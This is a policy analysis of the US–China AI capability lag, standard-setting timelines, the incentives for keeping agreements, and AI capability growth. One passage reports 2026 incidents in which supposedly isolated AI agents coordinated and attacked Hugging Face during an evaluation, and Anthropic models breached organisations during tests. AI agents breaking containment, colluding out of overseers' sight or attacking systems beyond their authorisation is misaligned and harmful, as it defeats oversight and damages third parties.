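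Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a follower rarely matches an earlier leader exactly. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three solutions. One can match the follower to the next leading model above its score, match it to the next one below, or compare smooth trends. Epoch's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that came out on 24 April 2026, give a different lag each way:

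- The next leading model above it, GPT-5, was 8.5 months old.
- The next one below it, OpenAI's o3-pro, was 10.4 months old.
- The gap to the current leader was 12.5 points, or 10.7 months at the trend rate.

The third figure is high because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro the day before. The same calculation gives 8.0 months when it uses the model that led two days earlier. A published lag can therefore vary by two or three months even if the tests are sound.

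### Estimates in months

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also publish estimates. AISI measures how well models carry out cyberattacks, and CAISI evaluates Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate, dated 16 October 2026, which also concerns cyber tasks.

| Source | Models compared | Ability | Lag |
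|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, on a model from June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

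The four-month figure is the lowest partly because Epoch AI used a generous rule for deciding when models matched. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The open model counted as matching the leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of estimates made by resampling the test results. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. The average gap between the leading model and the best open model on the same day was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is nearly seven months of progress at the trend rate.

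AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a leading closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, but only matched one from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. The lag was therefore greater on the work that more closely resembles a real attack. The gap had still narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for earlier open-weight models. Epoch used different tests, so its October figure does not show that the gap widened again.

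The gap between open and closed models only approximates the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed. In Epoch's scores from June 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max was half a point ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. That difference is well within the margin of error, but it could grow if more Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

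### Scores on the same date

Some reports give a much smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. An AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) attributes a similar figure, 2.7%, to Stanford University's AI Index.

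Bloomberg's 3% gap comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Percentage gaps between scores tend to shrink as the scores approach the maximum. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 out of 100, compared with 16.6). Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

Less than eight weeks later, the Artificial Analysis index gave the opposite impression. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% lower. In the meantime, American companies had released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how quickly the leaders'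 scores rose on the same test.

### How long a leader stays in front

The top-ranked model changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. In its June scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but in a later edition Claude Fable 5 is ahead by 0.8.

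Companies hold the lead longer than individual models do, because a company's new model often overtakes its previous one. In the later edition, first place passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI held it for about seven months in 2025 with four successive models. The only other companies to lead were Anthropic and Google, so the leader was always an American company.

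### Developers within six and twelve months

The table uses each developer's best score in Epoch AI's data among models released up to 2 August 2026. It converts each score's distance from that of Claude Fable 5, the leader on that date, into months at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
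| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 7.0 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.0 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.4 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
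| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 12.6 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 16.6 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 |

Four developers were within six months of the frontier, two from each country, and ten were within twelve. The six-month count is sensitive to small errors in the scores because four companies are just outside the cutoff. If the leader's score is held fixed and each other developer's score could be anywhere in its 90% confidence interval, the six-month count could range from two to eight, while the twelve-month count would stay between nine and eleven.

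If companies are grouped by government, the number falls to two at either distance. At three months it is one, because only Anthropic and OpenAI remain and both are American. A third country, France, appears only at about 17 months. The United Kingdom could arguably be counted too, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and one of Epoch's datasets lists it as both American and British. An agreement between governments could therefore cover all ten companies with two parties, or three with the United Kingdom.

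Chinese developers are advancing faster, and more of them are close to the best Chinese models. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier. Moonshot has since lost the domestic lead and regained it. By July 2026, it was claiming that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. That claim was optimistic, since Epoch's index puts Kimi K3 five points below them.

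The developers' order had probably changed again by late November. Tom's Hardware places OpenAI, Google and Meta between Claude Fable 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. Google and Meta trailed Moonshot in the August table, so either they have since overtaken it or the two indexes weight abilities differently.

How far a developer trails the leaders is also a poor guide to whether a regime can safely leave it out. In October, Epoch researchers reported that GLM-5.3, a model six or seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

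### Computing power and access to chips

Computing power indicates what a developer could build, and it can differ widely from benchmark results, which measure what the developer has already released. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out nine months later and scored two to three points higher, although Epoch estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about one fiftieth as many. It also roughly matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the computing power. Epoch calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the Grok 4 figure is unlikely to be wrong by enough to remove the difference.

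A developer can be further behind in computing power than in capability, because it can use better methods and learn from what the leader has already shown to work. But a developer with more chips can run more experiments and serve more users, and a score for one model does not measure these advantages.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total. The dataset covered only perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and predates the construction of 2026, so the shares are a rough guide to the size of the American advantage in early 2025.

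Shares by location can also mislead, because companies can rent chips abroad. Chinese developers have rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which a national total would assign to the host country. The US Department of Commerce has since tightened its rules on such rentals, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases as a result. DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Tom's Hardware projects that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if labs also can no longer learn from American models' outputs.

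In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that advanced chips and memory are the main limit on Chinese AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra power cannot replace the chips it lacks. She also does not think talent will close the gap soon. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about one twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

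Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the policies imply that a larger lead is always better. If so, measuring the lead more accurately will not by itself make American officials more willing to accept limits, because no agreed figure would satisfy them.

### Unreleased models

The estimates in months above all compare models that companies have released or let others test. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It also can't score a model on its index without enough public results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has no score in the August data, although AISI tested it in April and recorded one of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen.

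A lead measured by release dates is off by the difference between how long each side holds its models back. If an American company keeps a model for four months before release and a Chinese company keeps one for one month, a measured American lead of seven months is really ten.

An unreleased model could also change the count of developers. Suppose that in August Anthropic had an internal model that scored five points higher than Claude Fable 5, a little over four months of progress, and nobody else had anything unreleased. Moonshot and Alibaba would then be more than six months behind, leaving only two American companies within six months of the lead. The number within twelve months would fall from ten to eight. A regime that relied on public scores would overestimate how many developers could still catch the leader.

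Restricted access has a similar effect. If a company offers its strongest model to only a few customers and a weaker version to everyone else, benchmarks that test the public version understate what the company and those customers can do.

### Tuning to tests and copying

Developers can train a model specifically for well-known tests. If followers do this more than leaders, published scores make the gap look too small. Epoch AI considers this plausible, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. With that correction, Kimi K3 would have been almost nine months behind in August instead of 4.4.

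The private results may instead overstate the lead. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower a model's score. Leading developers, too, can tune their models to public tests, which would make the public results overstate their lead.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories have made rapid progress this way, though several of the laboratories deny it. A distilled model may be just as capable as its scores indicate, so the measured gap can be correct on the day, but copying affects how long the gap will last. If the follower can keep copying, it will catch up faster than it could by independent work, and an estimate of the lead based on the cost of repeating that work will be too high. If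 the leader stops the copying, as Anthropic tried to do with stronger defences in October, the follower may drop back even though its existing models are as good as before.

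## Long timelines: the years that institutions need

Followers trail the leading developers by months, but institutions usually need years to write a rule and bring it into force. Short timelines also weaken promises, because a developer has less reason to keep one if the race may soon be over. Faster drafting helps institutions keep up, and faster detection of cheating gives developers more reason to keep their promises.

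### From proposal to published standard

An ISO standard must pass several votes. Under the 2026 rules of ISO/IEC, a committee's members first vote on whether to begin work. This vote lasts 12 weeks by default and at least eight. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and four or five of the countries in favour must nominate experts. The experts then write a working draft, which can take any length of time. National bodies normally comment on the next version for 8 to 16 weeks. All full members then vote on the draft standard for three months, and ISO requires a two-thirds majority on the committee and no more than a quarter of all votes against. According to Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a course for committee members, translation takes eight weeks before that vote, and the committee may add a final eight-week ballot.

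Drafting a standard can take longer than translating, voting on and publishing it combined. The planner that ISO gives its committees allows 23 months for drafting on a 36-month track and 11 months on a 24-month track. Both tracks leave 13 months for the later steps, so a committee on the faster track saves time only by agreeing on a text sooner.

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to 12 months. This limit excludes up to 24 months of preliminary study. It also excludes any time that laboratories spend trying out a test method together, and a standard for evaluating dangerous AI capabilities would need such trials. The shortest path in the Norwegian course takes nine months, but it skips the early drafts, so it suits only a committee that starts with a nearly finished text.

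Standards often take longer than the default. Cihon wrote in United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* in 2019 that a standard normally takes no more than four years once work begins. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* reports that Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, said ISO/IEC's standard on AI risk management took four to five years and called that far too long. European standards take six years on average. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting this to four, partly by letting firms use interim documents to support claims of compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal.

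Publishing a standard doesn't give it legal force, which can take much longer. Cihon gives the example of the privacy principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The principles had no substantive enforcement for nearly 40 years, until the EU acted after Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance. Most of that delay reflects a lack of political interest, so the case shows how long principles can remain advisory when governments are in no hurry, rather than how long enforcement has to take.

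### The late standards for the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing example of an AI law that relies on standards for its details. *European standardization in flux* describes the procedure (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026). The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements and a deadline. Technical committees draft the standards, and consultants check each draft against the law. The Commission can then cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows a cited standard is then presumed to comply.

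The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, those in sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing and medical devices, in May 2023. The committees missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The rest were still under development, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

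The EU responded by delaying its rules for stand-alone high-risk uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028 (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission wanted the standards and guidelines ready before the rules applied. Large technology firms had also lobbied for looser rules, according to media reports cited in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU only gained time. Missing standards are therefore a documented cause of the delay, but probably not the only one.

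More than 1,000 experts take part in the committee, the largest in either of the two main European bodies, so a shortage of experts doesn't explain the lateness. Hennessy and Mügge point instead to the content of the standards, some of which have to settle how much bias in an algorithm is acceptable. Engineers have no special authority to answer that ethical question. A standard on protecting model weights would raise fewer such questions, but a threshold that stops the release of a dangerous model would raise a similar one, because someone has to decide how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable.

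By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for the general-purpose models that concern a frontier regime. If it requested them in January 2027 and the first standard again took 41 months, it would appear in June 2030, or in January 2033 at the European average of six years.

### Law, testers and verification

Besides a published standard, a working regime needs governments to agree on what is binding, pass it into law and qualify people to test for compliance. Governments also need tools to check one another. The table gives one documented duration for each stage, from the AI Act where possible and from other fields where AI has no record yet.

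| Stage | Case | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on binding terms | AI Act, from proposal to publication | 3 years 3 months |
| Voting to start a standard | ISO/IEC default | 12 weeks |
| Drafting it | ISO's 36-month track | 23 months |
| Translating, voting and publishing | ISO's 36-month track | 13 months |
| Bringing the law into effect | AI Act's stand-alone high-risk uses, from publication | 3 years 5 months |
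| Qualifying the first testers | EU medical devices, from first applications | 14 months |
| Developing verification tools | Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests | 20 years |

The figure for testers comes from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. Certification bodies could apply to work under it from November 2017, and the first qualified in January 2019. The figure for verification comes from an international group of scientific experts who designed and tested a seismic network between 1976 and 1996, the year states adopted a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The work took that long in large part because the treaty was deadlocked for years.

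Nobody knows how long verification tools for AI would take to develop. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that satellites can find large data centres but cannot reveal what kind of model a company is training inside. According to Leicht, researchers have made real progress on making verification technically possible, but not on making it trustworthy to governments that suspect one another of spying.

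Adding up the rows would exaggerate the total time, because some stages can overlap. For example, the Commission asked for the AI Act's standards 14 months before the Act was published. Even so, the Act will have taken about seven years and four months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its full application in August 2028. Creating the Act was also easier in one respect than creating a global regime would be, because the EU already had a parliament, a court and recognised standards bodies.

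### Why a short horizon weakens a promise

Even if the institutions already existed, the developers would have to prefer keeping the rule to breaking it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), they prefer keeping it only if w, the weight each puts on the next round, is at least 0.5.

Let each round last a year, and suppose a developer gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.95 when it is sure the race will continue. Now suppose the race may end before the next round with probability p, after which nobody can reward or punish anyone. The weight becomes

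w = 0.95 × (1 − p).

If p is 0.05, w is about 0.90, and keeping the rule is worth about 31 while breaking it is worth about 14. If p is 0.5, w falls to about 0.48, just below the threshold. Keeping the rule is then worth 5.7 and breaking it 5.9, so the developer breaks it. The agreement fails once p exceeds about 0.47.

A leading developer is more sensitive to the end of the race because it loses less when cooperation stops. If its payoff without cooperation (P) is 2.5, it needs a weight of 0.80 and will abandon the rule once p exceeds 16%. If P is 2.8, the limit is about 4%. A long lead and a short timeline therefore do more damage together than either does alone. The prize (T) may also grow near the finish. If T rose from 5 to 9, a developer with P at 1 would need a weight of 0.75, and the highest tolerable p would fall from 47% to 21%.

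A known end date is worse for compliance than an uncertain one. If both developers know which round is the last, neither has a reason to comply in it, because a breach can't be punished in a later round. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Developers who are unsure of the date can still cooperate as long as the end is unlikely to come in the next round.

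Quicker detection offsets a short horizon. Suppose p is still 50% a year, but rivals can discover and answer a breach within three months. The chance that the race ends in a given quarter is only 16%, and the weight on the next quarter is 0.83, well above 0.5. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on how long detection takes relative to the time left in the race. A regime with two years left and monthly inspections could be more stable than one with ten years left and an inspection every five years.

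The calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that nobody can punish the winner after the race. If a losing country could refuse to trade with the winner, withhold chips or retaliate in some other way, a breach would still have consequences. The assumption is most plausible if winning brings a military or economic advantage so decisive that retaliation would be useless.

One benefit of a short horizon is that, in Fearon's model, states hold out for less time over a deal that will not last long. With the same two deals and costs as before, the expected delay is nearly five years if the states are certain the race will go on, and about four months if the race has a 50% chance of ending each year. But they may settle that quickly only because they do not expect to keep the deal.

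### Durations beside forecasts

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, partly because they define it differently. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has a question about "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a form of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and complete part of a difficult video game. A harder question about the "first general AI system" adds a long adversarial Turing test and the robotic assembly of a model car.

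The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. The group has since updated its estimates, including in April 2026, so the scenario belongs at the fast end of the range and is not the group's current median.

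The table compares these forecasts with three regimes that start in January 2027. The fastest uses ISO's shortest route for a text that already exists. The next follows ISO's default pace and then takes 14 months to qualify testers. The slowest takes as long as the AI Act.

| Date | What would happen | Definition or condition |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence in *AI 2027* | A scenario from April 2025 |
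| December 2027 | ISO publishes a borrowed text | 8-week vote, then 9 months |
| August 2028 | Metaculus: weakly general AI | Forecast on 26 July 2026 |
| June 2031 | ISO standard with first testers | 3 + 36 + 14 months |
| October 2032 | Metaculus: first general AI system | Forecast on 26 July 2026 |
| May 2034 | Regime as slow as the AI Act | 7 years 4 months |
| 2047 | Superforecasters' median for general AI | Survey of April–May 2026; assumes arrival before 2100 |
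| 2050 | Experts' median for general AI | Same survey and condition |

A regime like the AI Act's would be ready well before the dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey but after both Metaculus dates. A standard developed on ISO's default schedule would be ready between the two Metaculus dates. Only a borrowed text would be ready by 2028, and it would still lack testers.

None of these forecasts is about transformative AI. A system could meet Metaculus's weaker definition without transforming much, and businesses might take years to use one that met the stronger definition. The survey's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree general AI exists before 2100, so about a fifth of the probability lies outside the dates in the table. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

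The forecasts can also provide a value for p in the repeated game. The next table assumes that the event ends the race and has the same chance of happening each year until it does.

| Forecast | Implied p per year | Weight on next year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 28% | 0.68 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 11% | 0.85 |
| Experts, about 40% by 2050 | 2% | 0.93 |

All three weights are above 0.5, so equal developers could keep a rule under any of these forecasts if they detected a breach within a year. A leader that needs a weight of 0.80 would keep the rule under the two lower forecasts but not under the first.

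The developers' own beliefs are what matter here, and some developers expect the end sooner than outside forecasters do. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. If the 30% covers the period to the end of 2027, his figures imply a 43% chance that it happens in 2028, given that it has not happened before then. The weight would then be 0.54. A developer that agreed with him would have little reason to honour a yearly inspection regime in 2028, even if the experts are right about 2050.

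### Fast agreements and what made them fast

Some agreements have taken much less time than the AI Act's standards. The European code of practice for general-purpose models covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Work on it began with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months later and about ten weeks after its deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The early signatories included no Chinese developer.

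The code is good evidence that experts can write detailed rules for frontier models in under a year. Independent chairs wrote the text and consulted nearly a thousand participants, but did not need a consensus among national delegations. They also had a law to interpret, since the AI Act already obliged the companies to manage serious risks and the code explained how. Counted from the proposal for the Act, the code took more than four years. It is also weaker than a harmonised standard because, according to European Parliament Research, only a harmonised standard gives a company the presumption of conformity.

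The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best-known case of rapid diplomacy, but it followed almost five years of talks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a test ban since October 1958. Those talks repeatedly failed over inspections on Soviet territory, which the United States wanted so that it could tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Negotiators from the three countries met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and ten days later initialled a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Their governments signed it on 5 August. The negotiators succeeded by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect the remaining kinds from outside the other's borders, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

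The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably also helped, because it frightened both governments into wanting some agreement. The treaty followed nine months later. The parties agreed quickly because they had spent years learning each other's positions and then chose a rule they could already verify. As a result, the treaty was limited in scope. The signatories went on testing underground, and France and China did not join.

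A similar shortcut for AI would cover whatever outsiders can already check. Anyone can test a model once a company releases it, and satellites can spot a very large data centre. Governments might therefore agree quickly to test released models or declare the largest sites. They would have to leave out what a laboratory does with an unreleased model, which is the part most like an underground test.

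### Whether the incidents of 2026 sped up agreement

Security incidents in the summer of 2026 tested whether shocks speed up diplomacy. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that more than half of the agents joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

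Several agreements followed the attack, but it did not cause all of them. Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI in May, two months before it. The attack is more likely to have influenced the channel for AI incidents, which the two governments announced on 26 September, about eleven weeks afterwards. Triolo guesses that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites would trigger the channel, and that closely resembles what happened in July. American developers signed the White House accord three days after the announcement. The timing suggests that the incidents influenced both the channel and the accord, although no published account establishes this, and no one accepted a binding limit in either.

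Europe did not move faster after the incidents either. The law postponing the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July, two weeks after the attack. Legislators had adopted it before the attack, but the new dates were still in place in October.

It is too early to conclude that the incidents of 2026 will not lead to a treaty. If one followed as quickly as the 1963 treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, it would not come until about April 2027. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2026 incidents were far less frightening than a nuclear crisis and Washington and Beijing had no half-finished treaty texts to return to. The Centre for Future Generations expects that meaningful cooperation may become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force political leaders to act. So far the incidents have produced a line of communication and a voluntary promise, the kinds of commitment that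 require the least of governments.

### Agreements made too early

Having plenty of time could create a different problem, according to Leicht. Each time a government "wakes up" to a new effect of AI during negotiations, it reconsiders which risks it fears and which benefits it wants. If talks begin with deepfakes and copyright and end with military advantage, the early compromises are worth little.

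The AI Act is his main example. It began as a technical law on product safety and nearly failed once general-purpose models became famous. Officials had traded concessions on regulatory grounds, but AI had since become a matter of economic policy and security, and important enough to affect elections. Decisions therefore moved from technical advisers to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust bargains that other people had made for other purposes.

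The longer a negotiation lasts, the more likely it is to be disrupted. Suppose each year brings a 30% chance of a change large enough to reopen the whole deal. Talks that last three years would then finish undisturbed 34% of the time, while talks that last six months would do so 84% of the time. On these assumptions, having more years before transformative AI would help only if negotiators worked faster or governments' opinions became more stable.

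The example supports Leicht's argument somewhat less than he wants, because the Act passed. Legislators reopened it during negotiation, added a chapter on general-purpose models, and amended it again in 2026, but most of its structure survived. A standard may be easier to adapt to such changes than a statute, since committees can revise it without going back to a parliament. His argument is stronger against a single comprehensive treaty, which states would find much harder to amend.

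Leicht recommends that governments prepare for agreements that follow a crisis. He suggests narrow, separate proposals, so that leaders at a late-night summit could adopt one without the rest. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments which wait until the dangers are unmistakable may no longer have time to build the capacity to respond. They recommend that governments start collecting information from developers, testing models before deployment and setting up secure channels with allies, but avoid heavy restrictions for now.

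The two positions are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Leaders in a crisis can adopt a text in one night if it has already been written, but training testers and building trusted verification tools take longer. Both tasks can start before governments agree on the rules.

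## Shallow timelines: how fast capability rises

Committees can start work early, but they also need some idea of the systems their rules will govern. How well they can predict those systems depends on how fast capability rises as well as on how many years remain. A steep rise makes standards obsolete while committees are still writing them and turns a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability.

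### A long wait and a sudden jump

Two hypothetical paths to transformative AI each take fifteen years. On both, the length of task that the best system can complete doubles twenty times. On the gradual path, it doubles every nine months. On the sudden path, it does not change for fourteen years, then doubles every 18 days for a year.

The two timelines are equally long, so a standards body has the same number of years on either path to train testers and acquire legal force. On the gradual path it can also revise its rules as systems improve, but on the sudden path, rules that worked during the fourteen-year plateau fail within weeks once the jump begins. ISO's fastest route to a standard takes nine months, and in that time during the jump, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would double fifteen times.

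On the gradual path, a developer with a six-month lead can always complete tasks about 1.6 times as long as its follower can. On the sudden path, the same lead gives no advantage during the plateau, but in the middle of the jump the leader can complete tasks about 1,000 times as long. Developers who had negotiated as equals for fourteen years could find within months that one of them was too far ahead for the others to catch up.

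A timeline can also be short and shallow. If only three doublings remained and each took a year, there would be little time to build institutions, but a rule written today would be off by at most a factor of eight.

Hobbhahn and colleagues use "takeoff speed" to mean only the pace of progress after transformative AI arrives. The growth rate before then determines how well a regime's rules fit when they come into force, while takeoff speed determines whether the regime can still react afterwards. Researchers can measure only the earlier rate today, and it is an uncertain guide to the later one, because progress could speed up once AI systems do most of the research, or slow down if chips or data run short.

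### How a standard ages

METR measures AI capability as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time, based on how long the task takes human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the more recent doubling time at roughly four months.

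If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

| Time elapsed | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 |
| 36 months | 35 | 512 |

If a committee on ISO's 36-month track starts when the best systems can do one-hour tasks, a test that is hard for them at the start would be trivial by the time the committee publishes. At the slower rate, the best systems would by then be able to do 35-hour tasks, nearly a working week. At the faster rate, they would be able to do 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work.

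Writing a standard for the systems the committee expects at publication is practical when publication is six months away, because the two growth rates then give forecasts that differ by a factor of only about 1.6. Over three years, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 14, so the committee would have to know the growth rate much better than anyone does.

A fixed limit on training compute weakens over time because developers can train increasingly capable models without exceeding it, whereas a fixed capability threshold covers more developers as followers pass it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. For the whole training process, the estimates range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. At those rates, after 36 months a developer could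 match the capability that the limit was meant to cover with between 1/43 and 1/1,000 of the compute.

### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

The six-month row of the table also applies to a developer six months ahead. Its horizon is 1.8 times its rival's if horizons double every seven months, and 2.8 times if they double every four. At the faster rate, the same six-month lead gives the follower more to fear and the leader more to gain by staying out of an agreement.

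A lag measured in months can therefore mislead when the pace of progress changes. A follower 7 points behind on Epoch AI's index is six months behind if scores rise by 14 points a year, but only three months behind if they rise by 28, even though the gap in points is the same.

How fast capability rises also affects which leads count as large. Suppose the nearest rival needs six months to catch up and the leader needs eight to get out of reach. If the leader's research then doubles in speed, it gets out of reach in four months, before the rival can catch up, and a lead that was safe to bargain over becomes decisive. Cunningham and colleagues warn of the same effect, in which small differences in technical skill between companies or countries open up large gaps in capability and power.

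### What the measurements can and cannot show

The best evidence of how fast capability rises comes from METR's time horizons, but models have repeatedly become too capable for the tasks used to measure them. The original task suite dates from March 2025. In January, METR (2026) published a revision that re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the series and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, horizons would grow about 5,000-fold in 36 months. Some of the other models could not be run on the new tasks because they were no longer publicly available. By May, fourteen weeks later, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable.

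METR extended the tests again on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do less well where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Measurement specialists have thus had to rebuild or extend their tests about every ten months, an interval less than a third as long as ISO's 36-month track.

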